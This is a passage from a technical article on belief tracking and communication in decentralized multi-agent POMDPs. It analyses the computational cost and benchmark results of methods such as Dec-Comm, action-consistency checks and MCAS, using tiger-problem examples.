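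This is exact only if the teammates' histories are independent given what the tracking agent knows. They aren't independent in the tiger problem, because all the agents listen to the same tiger. If agent 2 heard "left", agent 3 probably did too. In the three-agent example, agent 1 gives each teammate a 0.58 chance of having heard "left". Treating the histories as independent gives 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34 for both having heard it, but the correct probability is 0.37. For both having heard "right", it gives 0.18 instead of 0.21.

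Multiplying w(c) by b(s | c) gives agent i's multi-agent belief, which combines the weights and joint beliefs in one table. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) stores this product directly. It fixes the other agents' policies and treats the state and the others' observation histories as the hidden state of a single-agent POMDP. One formula then updates both the joint beliefs and the weights. This simplifies the bookkeeping but doesn't reduce the calculation, because the table has the same number of entries.

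### Counting the beliefs and the updates

Suppose there are n agents and each of agent i's lists has m entries once it has extended them. Agent i has n − 1 teammates, so the lists contain (n − 1)m beliefs in total. A combination takes one entry from each of the n − 1 lists, so there are m × m × … × m = mⁿ⁻¹ combinations, each with its own joint belief. Agent i therefore stores

(n − 1)m + mⁿ⁻¹

beliefs. Each one results from a single Bayes update, so the same expression gives the number of updates per step. If the lists have different lengths, the total is the sum of the lengths plus their product, which is how Asmar and Kochenderfer write it. Without exact reconstruction, only the sum remains.

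Here are the numbers for the tiger problem after five steps, when m = 32:

| Agents | Beliefs in the lists | Combinations | Updates in the fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,088 |
| 4 | 96 | 32,768 | 32,864 |
| 5 | 128 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,704 |
| 8 | 224 | 34,359,738,368 | 34,359,738,592 |

When the number of agents rises from two to eight, the lists grow by a factor of seven and the number of combinations by a factor of about a billion. With five agents, about one update in 8,000 is for the lists.

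The tiger problem has only two states, so its beliefs take up little space. Suppose a larger problem has 100 states and each probability takes 8 bytes, so a belief takes 800 bytes. Suppose also that each list has 200 entries, the maximum that Asmar and Kochenderfer allowed in their experiments. The last column assumes a billion multiplications per second and about 10,000 multiplications per update.

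| Agents | Combinations | Storage for the joint beliefs | Time to update them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 160 kB | 2 milliseconds |
| 3 | 40,000 | 32 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 8 million | 6.4 GB | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | 1.28 TB | 4.5 hours |

The lists themselves take 160 kB for each teammate, or 640 kB for a team of five.

In these formulas m is the length of a list after the agent extends it. If agent i starts a step with 200 entries per list and each teammate has two possible observations, the lists grow to 400 entries, and a three-agent team has 160,000 combinations rather than 40,000. When teammates' messages rule out some entries, agent i can avoid some of this work by deleting those entries after it extends the lists and before it updates the joint beliefs.

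### Why the number of updates is the obstacle

A single update takes little computation. For each of the |S| next states, the agent adds up |S| products to get the predicted probability, then multiplies it by the probability of the observations. This takes six multiplications in the tiger problem. With 100 states it takes 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 multiplications, or about 10 microseconds at the speed assumed above.

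An agent can reduce the computation further by reusing predictions. New combinations that come from the same old combination and joint action share a predicted belief, so the agent needs to compute it only once. In a three-agent team with two possible observations each, four new combinations share each prediction. With 100 states, this cuts the multiplications per combination from 10,100 to about 2,600. If each state can lead to only a few others, the agent can also skip transitions with probability zero.

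Storage is less of a limit than it looks, because the agent can recompute the joint beliefs from its own observations and the past joint actions instead of storing them. It starts from the initial belief and follows one possible sequence of teammates' observations to the present, adds the result to the total it is computing, then steps back and tries the next sequence. It holds only one joint belief for each past step. If the lists are complete, the number of updates is less than double the number of combinations for a two-agent tiger team, and about a third more than the number of combinations for three agents. This could reduce the 1.28 TB in the table to a few kilobytes, but the agent would still have to work through 1.6 billion combinations.

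The only way to shorten the calculation substantially is to reduce the number of combinations. For eight agents in the tiger problem, the fifth step takes about 200 billion multiplications, or three and a half minutes at a billion per second. The sixth step has 128 times as many combinations and takes more than seven hours.

### Growth over time and growth with the team

If every teammate has |Ω| possible observations per step and the agent deletes nothing, each list has |Ω|ᵗ entries after t steps. The number of combinations is

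(|Ω|ᵗ)ⁿ⁻¹ = |Ω|⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵗ

The exponent is the number of teammates multiplied by the number of steps. One more step multiplies the number of combinations by |Ω|ⁿ⁻¹, and one more agent multiplies it by |Ω|ᵗ, the length of one teammate's list. For five agents after five steps of the tiger problem, another step multiplies the number of combinations by 16 and another agent multiplies it by 32.

The growth over time is a problem even for a team of two. Wu and colleagues point out that the two-agent tiger problem has 2²⁰⁰ possible joint histories after 100 steps. They count both agents' observations because every agent in their algorithm keeps the same set of joint histories. An agent that uses its own observations has to consider only its teammate's, but that still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to list.

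Nair and colleagues measured the effect in a planner that computes one agent's best policy while the other's stays fixed. On the two-agent tiger problem, it took 0.02 seconds for a horizon of four steps, 0.11 for five, 1.36 for six and 30 for seven, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. Their analysis predicts that each extra step multiplies the work by 12, with a factor of 3 × 2 from the planning agent's own actions and observations and a factor of 2 from its teammate's observations. A tracker that is already acting knows its own history, so its work grows only by the factor of 2.

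Capping each list at m entries keeps the number of combinations at or below mⁿ⁻¹, however long the team runs. The exponent n − 1 still grows with the team, so a larger team needs much shorter lists to stay under the same limit. If an agent can handle a million combinations per step, each list can have a million entries in a team of two, 1,000 in a team of three, 100 in a team of four, 31 in a team of five and only seven in a team of eight.

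With the same budget, taking a million as 2²⁰, an agent on a tiger team can track one teammate for 20 steps without deleting anything. It can go ten steps with two teammates, five with four, and two with seven. A computer a thousand times faster would add ten steps with one teammate, five with two, and two with seven.

### What two-agent tests leave out

With two agents, there is one teammate and one list, so each combination is a single entry and there are m combinations. For exact reconstruction, the formula gives m + m = 2m, which is twice the amount for keeping the list alone, however long the list is. A test with two agents can show how the list grows over time and how well an algorithm shortens it, but not how much combining lists adds, because there is only one list.

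Most tests in this literature have two agents. Asmar and Kochenderfer report 20 test cases, counting variants of the same problem separately. Fifteen have two agents, four have three and one has four. With lists at the cap of 200 entries, going from two agents to four would raise the number of combinations from 200 to 8 million. The lists in most of their tests stayed well below the cap, and Asmar and Kochenderfer used conflation, which multiplies the agents' beliefs together, instead of exact joint updates. *Supporting Code for Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, from SISL, their Stanford laboratory, includes an example run of the three-agent tiger problem with the same cap and approximation.

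Even with only two agents, the number of possibilities to list can be a product if the tracking agent also predicts which joint action its teammate will select. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* describes an algorithm for this case. Agent 1 lists every set of observations that agent 2 might have and has not shared. For each set, it computes the joint belief and the best joint action at that belief. For each action, it then adds up the weights of the sets that favor it, which gives the probability that the team would choose that action if it pooled its observations. Agent 1 selects the most probable action if its probability is above a threshold. Otherwise the agents communicate.

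Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" once in the tiger problem. If agent 2 also heard "left", which has probability 0.58, the pooled choice would be to open the right-hand door. With a threshold of 0.7, agent 1 would communicate.

Agent 1 also has to check that agent 2 will select the same action. Agent 2 runs the same algorithm on its own observations, which agent 1 does not know. So for each set of observations that agent 2 might have, agent 1 works through every set that agent 2 would think agent 1 might have. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of possible sets for agent 2 times the number for agent 1. If each agent has ten unshared sounds in the tiger problem, the product is 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, while a list for the teammate alone has 1,024 entries.

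The published simulations kept both numbers small. Two agents looked for fires in a grid of cells, and each observation showed a cell as empty or on fire with 0.75 accuracy. On a 2 × 2 grid, each agent had one unshared observation when it planned, so there were two possibilities per agent. On a 4 × 4 grid, each had two unshared observations, so there were four possibilities per agent.

The smaller grid shows what an agent can gain from these calculations. Both agents had observed the same cell and found it empty, but neither knew what the other had seen. Using only its own evidence, each agent would have had both of them observe that cell again. By considering what its teammate might have observed, each agent worked out that the team probably knew enough about that cell and chose to observe a different one. A team that shared all its observations would have made the same choice. Over 25 runs,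 the average return, measured with everyone's observations, was −1.31, compared with −1.37 for agents that planned on their own evidence. The example shows that the method can find the better action, but the gap in returns is smaller than the reported margins of 0.12 to 0.16, so the results don't establish how much that action improves the return.

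## Tracking only what every teammate can compute

Agents that act on private observations may choose different joint actions, and checking for this takes a lot of computation. In *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005) avoid the problem by having each agent ignore its own observations when it chooses an action, unless it has already broadcast them to the team.

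Before the agents act, a planner computes a joint policy for a team that shares everything, which is easier than solving the Dec-POMDP. While acting, each agent tracks the same distribution over possible joint beliefs and uses it to apply that policy. Later papers call the method Dec-Comm. Roth's thesis gives the fullest account, and the figures here come from it.

### Growing the tree

The agents represent the distribution as a tree. It starts as a single leaf that holds the starting belief and has probability 1. After each joint action a, every agent replaces each leaf with one new leaf for every joint observation o that the team could have received. A leaf contains

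- a joint belief, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule from the old leaf's belief b;
- a probability, which is the old leaf's probability times P(o | b, a);
- the joint observation history that leads to it.

An agent that tracks only what every teammate can compute counts possibilities as in exact reconstruction, but does not fix its own observations. Its tree has |Ω|ⁿᵗ leaves after t steps, compared with |Ω|⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵗ combinations for an agent that uses what it has observed. In the two-agent tiger problem, each leaf produces four new leaves per step instead of two. To stay in agreement, each agent tracks possibilities that it privately knows to be false.

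In the tiger problem, both agents start by listening, and the tree's four leaves are the four cases from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.29, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.29. If the agents listen again, the tree has 16 leaves. The leaf in which both agents heard "left" twice has probability 0.29 × 0.428 = 0.124, where 0.428 is the probability that both hear "left" when the joint belief is already 0.845. The other leaves work the same way, and depend only on how many of the four sounds were "left":

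| "Left" sounds out of four | Number of leaves | Probability of each leaf | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.124 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.061 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.061 | 0.155 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.124 | 0.033 |

The 16 leaves contain only five different beliefs. Roth keeps the leaves separate because an agent needs the histories to work out which leaves a teammate's message rules out.

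### Choosing an action from the tree

The simplest way to use the tree, averaging its joint beliefs and looking up the policy's action for the average, can give the wrong action. In Roth's example, the best joint action is A when the probability of some state is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and B in between. The team starts at 0.5, and after one step its joint belief is either 0.1 or 0.9. A is the best action in both cases, but the average is still 0.5, so the team would choose B.

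Roth's rule, called Q-POMDP, averages the value of each action instead. For a single joint belief b, the value of joint action a is

Q(b, a) = Σₛ R(s, a) · b(s) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)

where γ is the discount factor, b′ is the joint belief after observing o, and V(b′) is the expected total reward from then on for a team that shares everything. The agent multiplies Q(b, a) for each leaf by the leaf's probability and adds up the results. The joint action with the highest total wins, and all the agents must break ties in the same way.

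After the first listen, Roth's totals are 29.2 for listening again and 10.1 for both agents opening the same door. Every other joint action has a negative total. The team therefore listens, and will keep listening forever if nobody communicates. Roth attributes this to the symmetry of the problem.

While the team listens without communicating, the leaves' beliefs always average 0.5, so the expected immediate reward for both agents opening the same door is always −15. Opening a door also resets the problem, so the future is then worth 0.9 × V(0.5). Listening has an immediate reward of −2, and its future is worth 0.9 times the average of V over the new leaves. That average is at least V(0.5), because V is convex and the new leaves' beliefs average 0.5. Listening therefore beats opening a door by at least 13, however many sounds the agents have heard.

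The total of 29.2 is also far too high for a silent team. Q-POMDP assumes that the agents will share all their observations from the next step onwards, so its value for listening includes rewards from doors they could then open. A team that never communicates receives a reward of −2 at every step, which adds up to −20 with a discount factor of 0.9.

### Deciding when to communicate

Each agent uses its private observations to decide whether to broadcast them. Before every action, it does the following:

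1. It finds the best joint action for the shared tree.
2. It makes a copy of the tree, deletes the leaves that contradict its own observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities.
3. It finds the best joint action for the smaller tree.
4. It uses the smaller tree to compare the values of the two actions. If the second is better by more than the cost of a message, the agent broadcasts all the observations it has not yet shared.

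The agents that receive the message delete the same leaves from their shared trees and repeat the procedure, because the message may give them a reason to reply. Each agent sends at most one message per step, so the exchange always ends. The method requires every message to reach the whole team before anyone acts.

Suppose agent 1 hears "left" after the first listen. That leaves two possible joint beliefs, 0.845 and 0.5, and the best action is still to listen, so agent 1 sends nothing. If it hears "left" again, the smaller tree has four leaves. Their joint beliefs are 0.967, 0.845, 0.845 and 0.5, with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.15. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 34.2 and listening is worth 32.8, so agent 1 broadcasts its two observations if a message costs less than about 1.5.

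If agent 2 heard one sound on each side, it has nothing to add and the team opens the right-hand door. If it heard "right" twice, the joint belief is 0.5, so it replies and the team listens again.

Neither agent sends a message if each heard one "left" and one "right", which happens with probability 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18. An agent that had heard the same sound twice would have sent a message, so the silence rules out 12 of the 16 leaves. The joint belief in the other four is 0.5. The algorithm still keeps all 16, which become 64 at the next listen. Roth lists understanding silence as future work.

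Roth also warns that the rule can bias the team's belief. An agent communicates only if its observations would change the joint action, so the team receives surprising evidence more often than evidence that confirms its current belief.

### How well it works in short runs

Roth ran 20,000 six-step simulations of the tiger problem. One team shared every observation, one followed the communication rule, and one sent messages at random, where each agent spoke with probability 0.2 per step. The three-agent version used a hearing accuracy of 0.65, and its random team spoke with probability 0.15.

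| Team | Mean reward | Messages per run | Observations sent per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, sharing everything | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| Two agents, Roth's rule | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Two agents, random messages | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Three agents, sharing everything | −3.00 | 15 | 15 |
| Three agents, Roth's rule | −4.93 | 1.78 | 5.01 |
| Three agents, random messages | −7.07 | 2.83 | 6.69 |

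A two-agent team that never communicated would listen six times and score −9.37. Compared with that, Roth's rule gets about 89 percent of the benefit of full communication with 18 percent of the messages. A team that sends as many observations at random gets only about 44 percent of the benefit, so the timing of messages clearly matters in this problem.

The team that shares everything does better because it can open a door after a single listen if both agents heard the same sound. Under Roth's rule, an agent has to hear the same sound twice before it communicates, which takes the team an extra step. Rewards vary a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 20 for Roth's rule and 28 for full communication, but over 20,000 runs the gap of 1.83 is several times larger than chance would explain.

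A third test used the Broadcast Channel problem for ten steps. The team that shared everything and the team that followed Roth's rule both scored 5.23, with 18 and 7.62 messages respectively. The random team scored 5.26 with 7.74 messages, so this problem gives no evidence that the rule picks good moments to communicate.

These runs were too short for the tree's size to become a problem. The agents chose six actions, so the tree grew at most five times before the last choice, to 1,024 leaves for two agents or 32,768 for three. Messages usually kept it much smaller.

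### How the exact tree fails in longer runs

The tree shrinks only when someone communicates. Roth points out that two agents who keep hearing alternating sounds would never communicate, and that their tree would soon be too large to store, so the thesis also describes a version that keeps a fixed number of sampled histories.

Wu and colleagues ran into this problem in 2009 when they tried to compare their own algorithm, which merges similar histories, with two earlier ones, Dec-Comm and BaGA-Comm. In BaGA-Comm, agents group similar histories and communicate when doing so would raise the expected reward. In the test problems, each agent had five or more possible observations, and the agents often stayed silent for ten steps or longer. BaGA-Comm and the exact version of Dec-Comm quickly ran out of memory and time. Of the earlier algorithms, only the sampled version of Dec-Comm could complete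 the tests.

With two agents and five possible observations each, ten silent steps produce 5²ˣ¹⁰ joint histories, or about 95 trillion. One of the test problems, in which two agents push boxes around a grid, has 100 states. At 8 bytes per probability, storing a joint belief for each history would take about 76 petabytes. Wu and colleagues used a computer with 2 GB of memory, which these beliefs would fill on the fifth silent step.

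These results are from a 2009 desktop computer, but newer hardware does not help much. Each silent step multiplies the tree's size by 25, so a machine with a thousand times as much memory could store it for six silent steps instead of four.

### Requiring only that the chosen actions agree

Roth's agents agree because they all track the same distribution. More recent work lets agents hold different beliefs and checks only that they will choose the same joint action. Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, developed a procedure for two robots that know each other's past actions but have not shared all their observations. Each robot makes three calculations:

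1. It finds the best joint action given its own belief.
2. It lists every sequence of observations that its teammate might have and not have shared. For each one, it works out the belief the teammate would hold and the joint action the teammate would choose.
3. It does the same for every sequence that it might itself have received, as far as its teammate can tell.

If all the calculations give the same joint action, both robots will choose it and neither needs to communicate. Otherwise they send each other some of their observations and repeat the check. The process must end, because robots that have shared all their observations have the same belief.

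Suppose the agents in the tiger problem have listened once and care only about the next reward. Agent 1 heard "left", so it prefers that both agents open the right-hand door. But if agent 2 heard "right", it would prefer the left-hand door. The check fails, so both agents send their observations.

The number of beliefs to examine grows exponentially with the length of the silence, but much more slowly than Roth's tree, because each robot processes the two lists separately instead of pairing their entries. With five possible observations and ten silent steps, the two lists together contain about 20 million sequences, while the tree has 95 trillion leaves.

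The reduced computation comes with a weaker guarantee. The robots choose an action that is best for each of them given its own belief, which may not be the best action given all their observations together.

Kundu and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated search for disaster victims that lasted 200 steps. Two robots that shared every observation sent 400 messages. With the three-part check, they sent between 238 and 250 on average, depending on the starting belief, and always chose the same joint action. Robots that did not communicate disagreed in at least 173 of the 200 steps on average. The averages for the three-part check show a saving of about 40 percent of the messages, although Kundu and colleagues report 40 to 60 percent. The larger savings came from a relaxed version, which lets a robot stay silent when its teammate will probably, but not certainly, agree. At its loosest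 setting, it cut messages by 56 to 58 percent, and the robots disagreed in two steps or fewer on average.

Sending fewer messages increased computing time. A run took about 1.3 seconds when the robots shared everything and 13 to 18 seconds with the full check. The relaxed version at its loosest setting took 53 to 409 seconds, because the robots went longer between messages and their lists grew longer. A variant that stops listing sequences once the preferred action is clear reduced this to between 30 and 147 seconds.

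*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* aims for the action that would be best if the two agents pooled their observations. Its algorithm goes through every pair of unshared histories, so an agent considers as many cases as Roth's tree has leaves.

For each pair, the agent must also evaluate every sequence of joint actions up to its planning horizon of L steps. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, it can compute the expected reward of each sequence from each starting state once and reuse the result for every pair. The work per sequence is then proportional to |S| instead of |S|ᴸ times the number of joint observations to the power L − 1. For the tiger problem with a horizon of three steps, this reduces the factor from 128 to 2, but the number of pairs stays the same.

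The guarantee holds with certainty if the agent's chosen action has probability 1 of being the best and probability 1 of being its teammate's choice. Otherwise the method multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability that both agents choose the best action. This is correct only if the two events are independent, and they usually aren't, because both depend on what the teammate observed.

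The tiger problem shows the error. Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" once, cares only about the next reward, and accepts any action with a probability above 0.5 of being best. It chooses to open the right-hand door. That action is best if agent 2 also heard "left", which has probability 0.58, and agent 2 will choose it in exactly the same case. The probability that both agents choose the best action is therefore 0.58, but the formula gives 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34.

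In the fire-detection test on the 4 × 4 grid, with four rounds of planning, the agents communicated in 12.5 percent of cases. They chose different joint actions in 25 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for agents that never communicated. Their average return, measured with everyone's observations, was −7.45, compared with −7.55 for the relaxed version of Kundu and colleagues' check, −7.57 without communication and −7.44 with full sharing. These differences are smaller than the reported error margins of 0.4 to 0.5, so the test does not show that either method improves the return. Both methods are limited to two agents so far.

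## Using messages to rule out possible beliefs

A message can rule out possible beliefs without containing any observations. When agent 2 suggests a joint action, agent 1 can eliminate the beliefs at which agent 2 would have suggested a different one. Asmar and Kochenderfer compare this to a friend suggesting a restaurant, from which you can infer that the friend thinks it is open and reasonably priced. In their algorithm, Multiagent Control via Action Suggestions (MCAS), the agents exchange suggestions at every step.

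### The algorithm

Before the agents act, a planner solves n + 1 problems. In each of the first n, a different agent controls the whole team but receives only its own observations. The solution for agent j is a policy πⱼ that maps agent j's belief to a joint action, and agent j uses it to make suggestions. The last problem is the ordinary MPOMDP, and the team uses its policy to make the final choice.

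Agent 1 acts as coordinator and keeps a list of possible beliefs for each teammate. At every step:

1. Each teammate j looks up the joint action that πⱼ gives for its own belief and sends it to agent 1 as a suggestion, σⱼ.
2. Agent 1 computes πⱼ(b) for every belief b in its list for teammate j, and deletes b if the result is not σⱼ.
3. If a list still has more than 200 entries, agent 1 merges the closest ones until 200 remain.
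4. Agent 1 combines its own belief with one belief from each list, using conflation. It does this for every combination and keeps the estimated joint belief with the highest count.
5. Agent 1 looks up the joint action for that estimate in the MPOMDP policy and broadcasts it.
6. Every agent carries out its part, receives an observation and updates its own belief. Agent 1 extends each list with the observations that the teammate could have received.

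Step 2 takes one policy lookup per entry, and each deletion also removes all the entries that would have grown from the deleted one. Suppose a teammate has |Ω| possible observations and the suggestions leave a fraction f of the entries on average. The list grows by a factor of |Ω| · f per step, so it stays short only if f is at most about 1/|Ω|. The suggestions therefore have to remove half the entries at each step in the tiger problem, and four-fifths in a problem with five observations. With five observations and no deletions or merging, the list would pass 200 entries at the fourth step. Merging identical beliefs also shortens the list, so the suggestions don't have to remove as many entries.

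A teammate updates its belief using only its own observations and the joint actions. Agent 2 could learn something about agent 1's observations from the broadcast action, but the algorithm does not use this information. If agent 2 did use it, agent 1 would have to account for that when extending the list.

The agents don't strictly need a coordinator, because any agent that receives all the suggestions can do the same calculation. Asmar and Kochenderfer expect this approach to work well when the lists are short. If every list has shrunk to one correct entry, all the agents compute the same estimate and choose the same joint action. With longer lists they may pick different entries, so they need a way to settle on one action. Asmar and Kochenderfer mention options such as voting or letting the agent with the shortest lists decide.

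### Alpha vectors

Agents can also send more precise messages if their policies consist of *alpha vectors*. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook that Kochenderfer co-wrote, defines an alpha vector as the expected total reward of one plan, listed for each possible state. A plan consists of a first action and a rule for what to do after each later observation. The value of the plan at belief b is

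α · b = Σₛ α(s) · b(s)

The agent computes this value for every vector and takes the first action of the plan with the highest value. The vector for that plan *dominates* at b.

The table shows five vectors for agent 2 in the two-agent tiger problem, with a hearing accuracy of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9. Agent 2 plans as if it controlled both agents and had only its own observations. After a door opens, the problem resets and agent 2 returns to plan C.

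| Plan | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Dominates when agent 2's probability of "tiger left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both open the right-hand door | 21.9 | −48.1 | 0.845 or higher |
| B: both listen; after "left" use A, after "right" use C | 12.3 | −13.7 | 0.7 |
| C: both listen; after "left" use B, after "right" use D | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| D: both listen; after "right" use E, after "left" use C | −13.7 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
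| E: both open the left-hand door | −48.1 | 21.9 | 0.155 or lower |

At a belief of 0.7, plan B is worth 0.7 × 12.3 − 0.3 × 13.7 = 4.5. Plans A and C are worth 0.9 and 2.1, so agent 2 follows plan B and suggests listening. A full policy has more vectors, but these five cover all the beliefs that agent 2 can reach by listening.

*Basics of Solving POMDPs*, an online tutorial, draws the beliefs of a two-state problem as a line from 0 to 1, which the vectors divide into segments. If agent 2 sends the index of its dominating vector, agent 1 knows which segment agent 2's belief is in. If agent 2 sends only its action, agent 1 knows only that the belief is in a segment whose plan starts with that action. Three of the five plans start with listening, so a message that says only "listen" leaves three possible segments.

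Asmar and Kochenderfer call the version that sends indices MCAS-α. The next table compares the two messages.

| Agent 2 heard | Its belief that the tiger is on the left | Suggested action | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.7 | both listen | B |
| right | 0.3 | both listen | D |
| left, left | 0.845 | both open right | A |
| left, right | 0.5 | both listen | C |
| right, left | 0.5 | both listen | C |
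| right, right | 0.155 | both open left | E |

After one sound, agent 2 suggests listening whatever it heard, so sending its suggested action removes nothing from agent 1's list. Sending the index removes one of the two entries. If agent 1 heard "left", the joint belief is either 0.845, where the team should open the right-hand door, or 0.5, where it should listen. Agent 1 knows which it is if it receives the index, but if it receives only the action, the two possibilities have equal counts and it chooses one at random.

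After two sounds, the action is as useful as the index. Each of the three possible suggestions matches only one belief.

Asmar and Kochenderfer also give a formula for the set of beliefs that are consistent with a suggested action, but as printed it is too strict. It requires every vector with that action to be at least as good as all the others, when one such vector is enough. In the example, no belief makes plans B, C and D all best at once, so the formula would give an empty set for "listen". The algorithm avoids this problem because it evaluates the policy at each belief instead of using the formula.

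### What the method assumes

The method depends on several assumptions:

- Agent 1 has an accurate copy of the policy that each teammate uses to make suggestions.
- Messages are free and always arrive intact, at every step.
- All agents start with the same belief.
- Every agent hears the final joint action and carries out its part.

These assumptions matter because a deletion is permanent. If agent 1's copy of a policy is slightly wrong, or a suggestion arrives garbled, agent 1 can delete the belief its teammate holds. Agent 1 could also end up with an empty list, and the published algorithm has no step for that case. Even with identical policies, an agent and its teammates have to break ties between equally good actions in the same way.

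The broadcast also keeps the lists shorter, because agent 1 always knows the last joint action. Asmar and Kochenderfer leave for future work how similar the copied policies need to be and what happens when agents do not follow the broadcast action. MCAS-α needs closer coordination than MCAS, because the agents must have the same vectors in the same order.

If messages are free and perfect, the agents could instead broadcast their observations, which would give every agent the exact joint belief. This would take no more messages than MCAS. In a team of n agents using MCAS, n − 1 agents send a suggestion and one broadcasts the action, so there are n messages per step, the same number as if every agent broadcast its observation.

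The messages are not shorter in the main test problems either. An agent in the tiger problem hears one of two sounds, but there are nine joint actions. Box pushing has five observations and 16 joint actions, and the Mars Rover problem has eight observations and 36 joint actions.

Suggestions would save more if the observations were large, such as camera images, or if a teammate were a person who found it easier to propose an action than to report everything they had seen. Asmar and Kochenderfer give cooperation between people and machines as a main motivation but tested only simulated agents.

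### How Asmar and Kochenderfer tested it

The 20 test scenarios are versions of seven benchmark problems from the Dec-POMDP literature. Besides the tiger problem, these are:

- Broadcast Channel, which Roth also used;
- Meeting in a 2 × 2 grid and Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid, in which the agents earn rewards for being in the same cell;
- Cooperative Box Pushing, in which one agent can push a small box alone but a large box takes two;
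- Wireless Networking, in which devices share a radio channel;
- Mars Rover, in which rovers carry out experiments at four sites, two of which need both rovers to drill at the same time.

Asmar and Kochenderfer ran each method 2,000 times per scenario on a laptop. Most runs lasted 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, but the wireless runs used 450 steps and a factor of 0.99.

Two of the comparison methods are especially useful for judging MCAS. One is the MPOMDP, in which the team shares every observation. The other is a single leader that controls the whole team using only its own observations. MCAS is useful to the extent that it outperforms the single leader and comes close to the MPOMDP's performance.

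On the original problems, the leader often did about as well as full sharing, which left nothing for messages to improve. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore made some problems harder, for example by making all starting states equally likely or by adding noise to the observations.

They conclude that sharing observations gives no advantage in problems such as Broadcast, Meeting and Wireless. Their scores support this for the original two-agent versions of Broadcast (9.4 for both methods) and Wireless (−152.8 for both), but not for the 3 × 3 Meeting problem, where full sharing scored 5.8 and the leader scored 3.6.

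The original problems also show little benefit from communication of any kind. Eight of the 20 scenarios have published scores for teams that cannot communicate, and in five of the eight, the best of those scores is within 3 percent of MCAS's. In box pushing, for example, the best score without communication is 224.4, compared with 223.0 for MCAS. The clear exception is the tiger problem, where the scores are 13.5 without communication and 58.5 for MCAS. These comparisons are rough, because the published scores come from other implementations and are sometimes reported without the starting conditions.

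### The tiger problem with two, three and four agents

MCAS came very close to full sharing in the tiger problem:

| Agents | Full sharing | MCAS-α | MCAS | One leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 108.5 | 108.5 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 153.0 | 152.8 | 152.8 | 121.3 |

The differences between full sharing and MCAS are no larger than the error margins, which are about 1 point or less for both methods.

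The hearing accuracy helps explain why MCAS did so well. At the standard 85 percent, one sound is enough for a leader to open a door. The value of that policy, calculated by hand, is 34.5, close to the simulated 34.3. So after the first sound, agent 2 suggests opening one of the doors, and agent 1 can infer from the suggestion exactly what agent 2 heard.

The suggestion is ambiguous only in rare cases. Suppose agent 1 has heard "right" twice and agent 2 has heard "left" twice. The joint belief is 0.5, so the team listens a third time. Agent 2 then believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.995 or 0.85, depending on what it hears, and in both cases it suggests opening the right-hand door. The index does not distinguish these beliefs either. The problem resets after a door opens, so every good plan that starts by opening the right-hand door continues in the same way, and one vector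 covers both beliefs. This would explain why MCAS and MCAS-α have the same score. Starting from an even belief, the agents reach this situation about 3 percent of the time (0.255 × 0.1275), which fits with a small loss.

### When the list is long

The two versions differ more on the other problems. The last column gives agent 1's maximum list length in each run, averaged over the runs, first for MCAS-α and then for MCAS. Asmar and Kochenderfer report list lengths only for the problems where MCAS had noticeably longer lists.

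| Problem | Agents | Full sharing | MCAS-α | MCAS | One leader | Longest list: MCAS-α; MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, noisy observations | 2 | 204.3 | 203.2 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 4.8; 192.1 |
| Wireless Networking | 2 | −152.8 | −152.8 | −153.0 | −152.8 | 1.0; 18.0 |
| Meeting on 27 cells, random start | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.5; 16.8 |
| Mars Rover, extra site, uniform start | 2 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 18.0 | 14.8 | 1.0; 3.0 |
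| Mars Rover, uniform start | 2 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.0; 2.0 |
| Mars Rover, uniform start | 3 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 19.7 | not reported |

Box pushing with noisy observations was the hardest case for deletion. Each agent observes what is directly in front of it (an empty cell, a wall, the other agent, a small box or a large box), and the observation is correct only half the time. Many beliefs lead to the same suggestion, so the longest list averaged 192 entries and exceeded the cap of 200 in 87.8 percent of runs. If those runs count as 200, the longest lists in the remaining runs averaged about 135 entries. With vector indices, the overall average was 4.8.

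Despite this, MCAS earned only about 2 percent less reward than full sharing, and it got 82 percent of full sharing's improvement over a single leader. Many of the beliefs in the long list probably led to the same good joint action, so agent 1 did not need to know which one was right. The wireless results are consistent with this, since the list reached 18 entries and the score barely changed. However, the single leader also did as well as full sharing on that problem, so agent 1 could have ignored the list altogether.

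Apart from noisy box pushing, lists exceeded the cap only in Meeting on 27 cells, in 3.2 percent of runs. Reward in Meeting on 27 cells fell from 2.2 with full sharing to 1.6, a much larger relative loss than in noisy box pushing, even though its average list was less than a tenth as long.

### When the list is short but the choice is wrong

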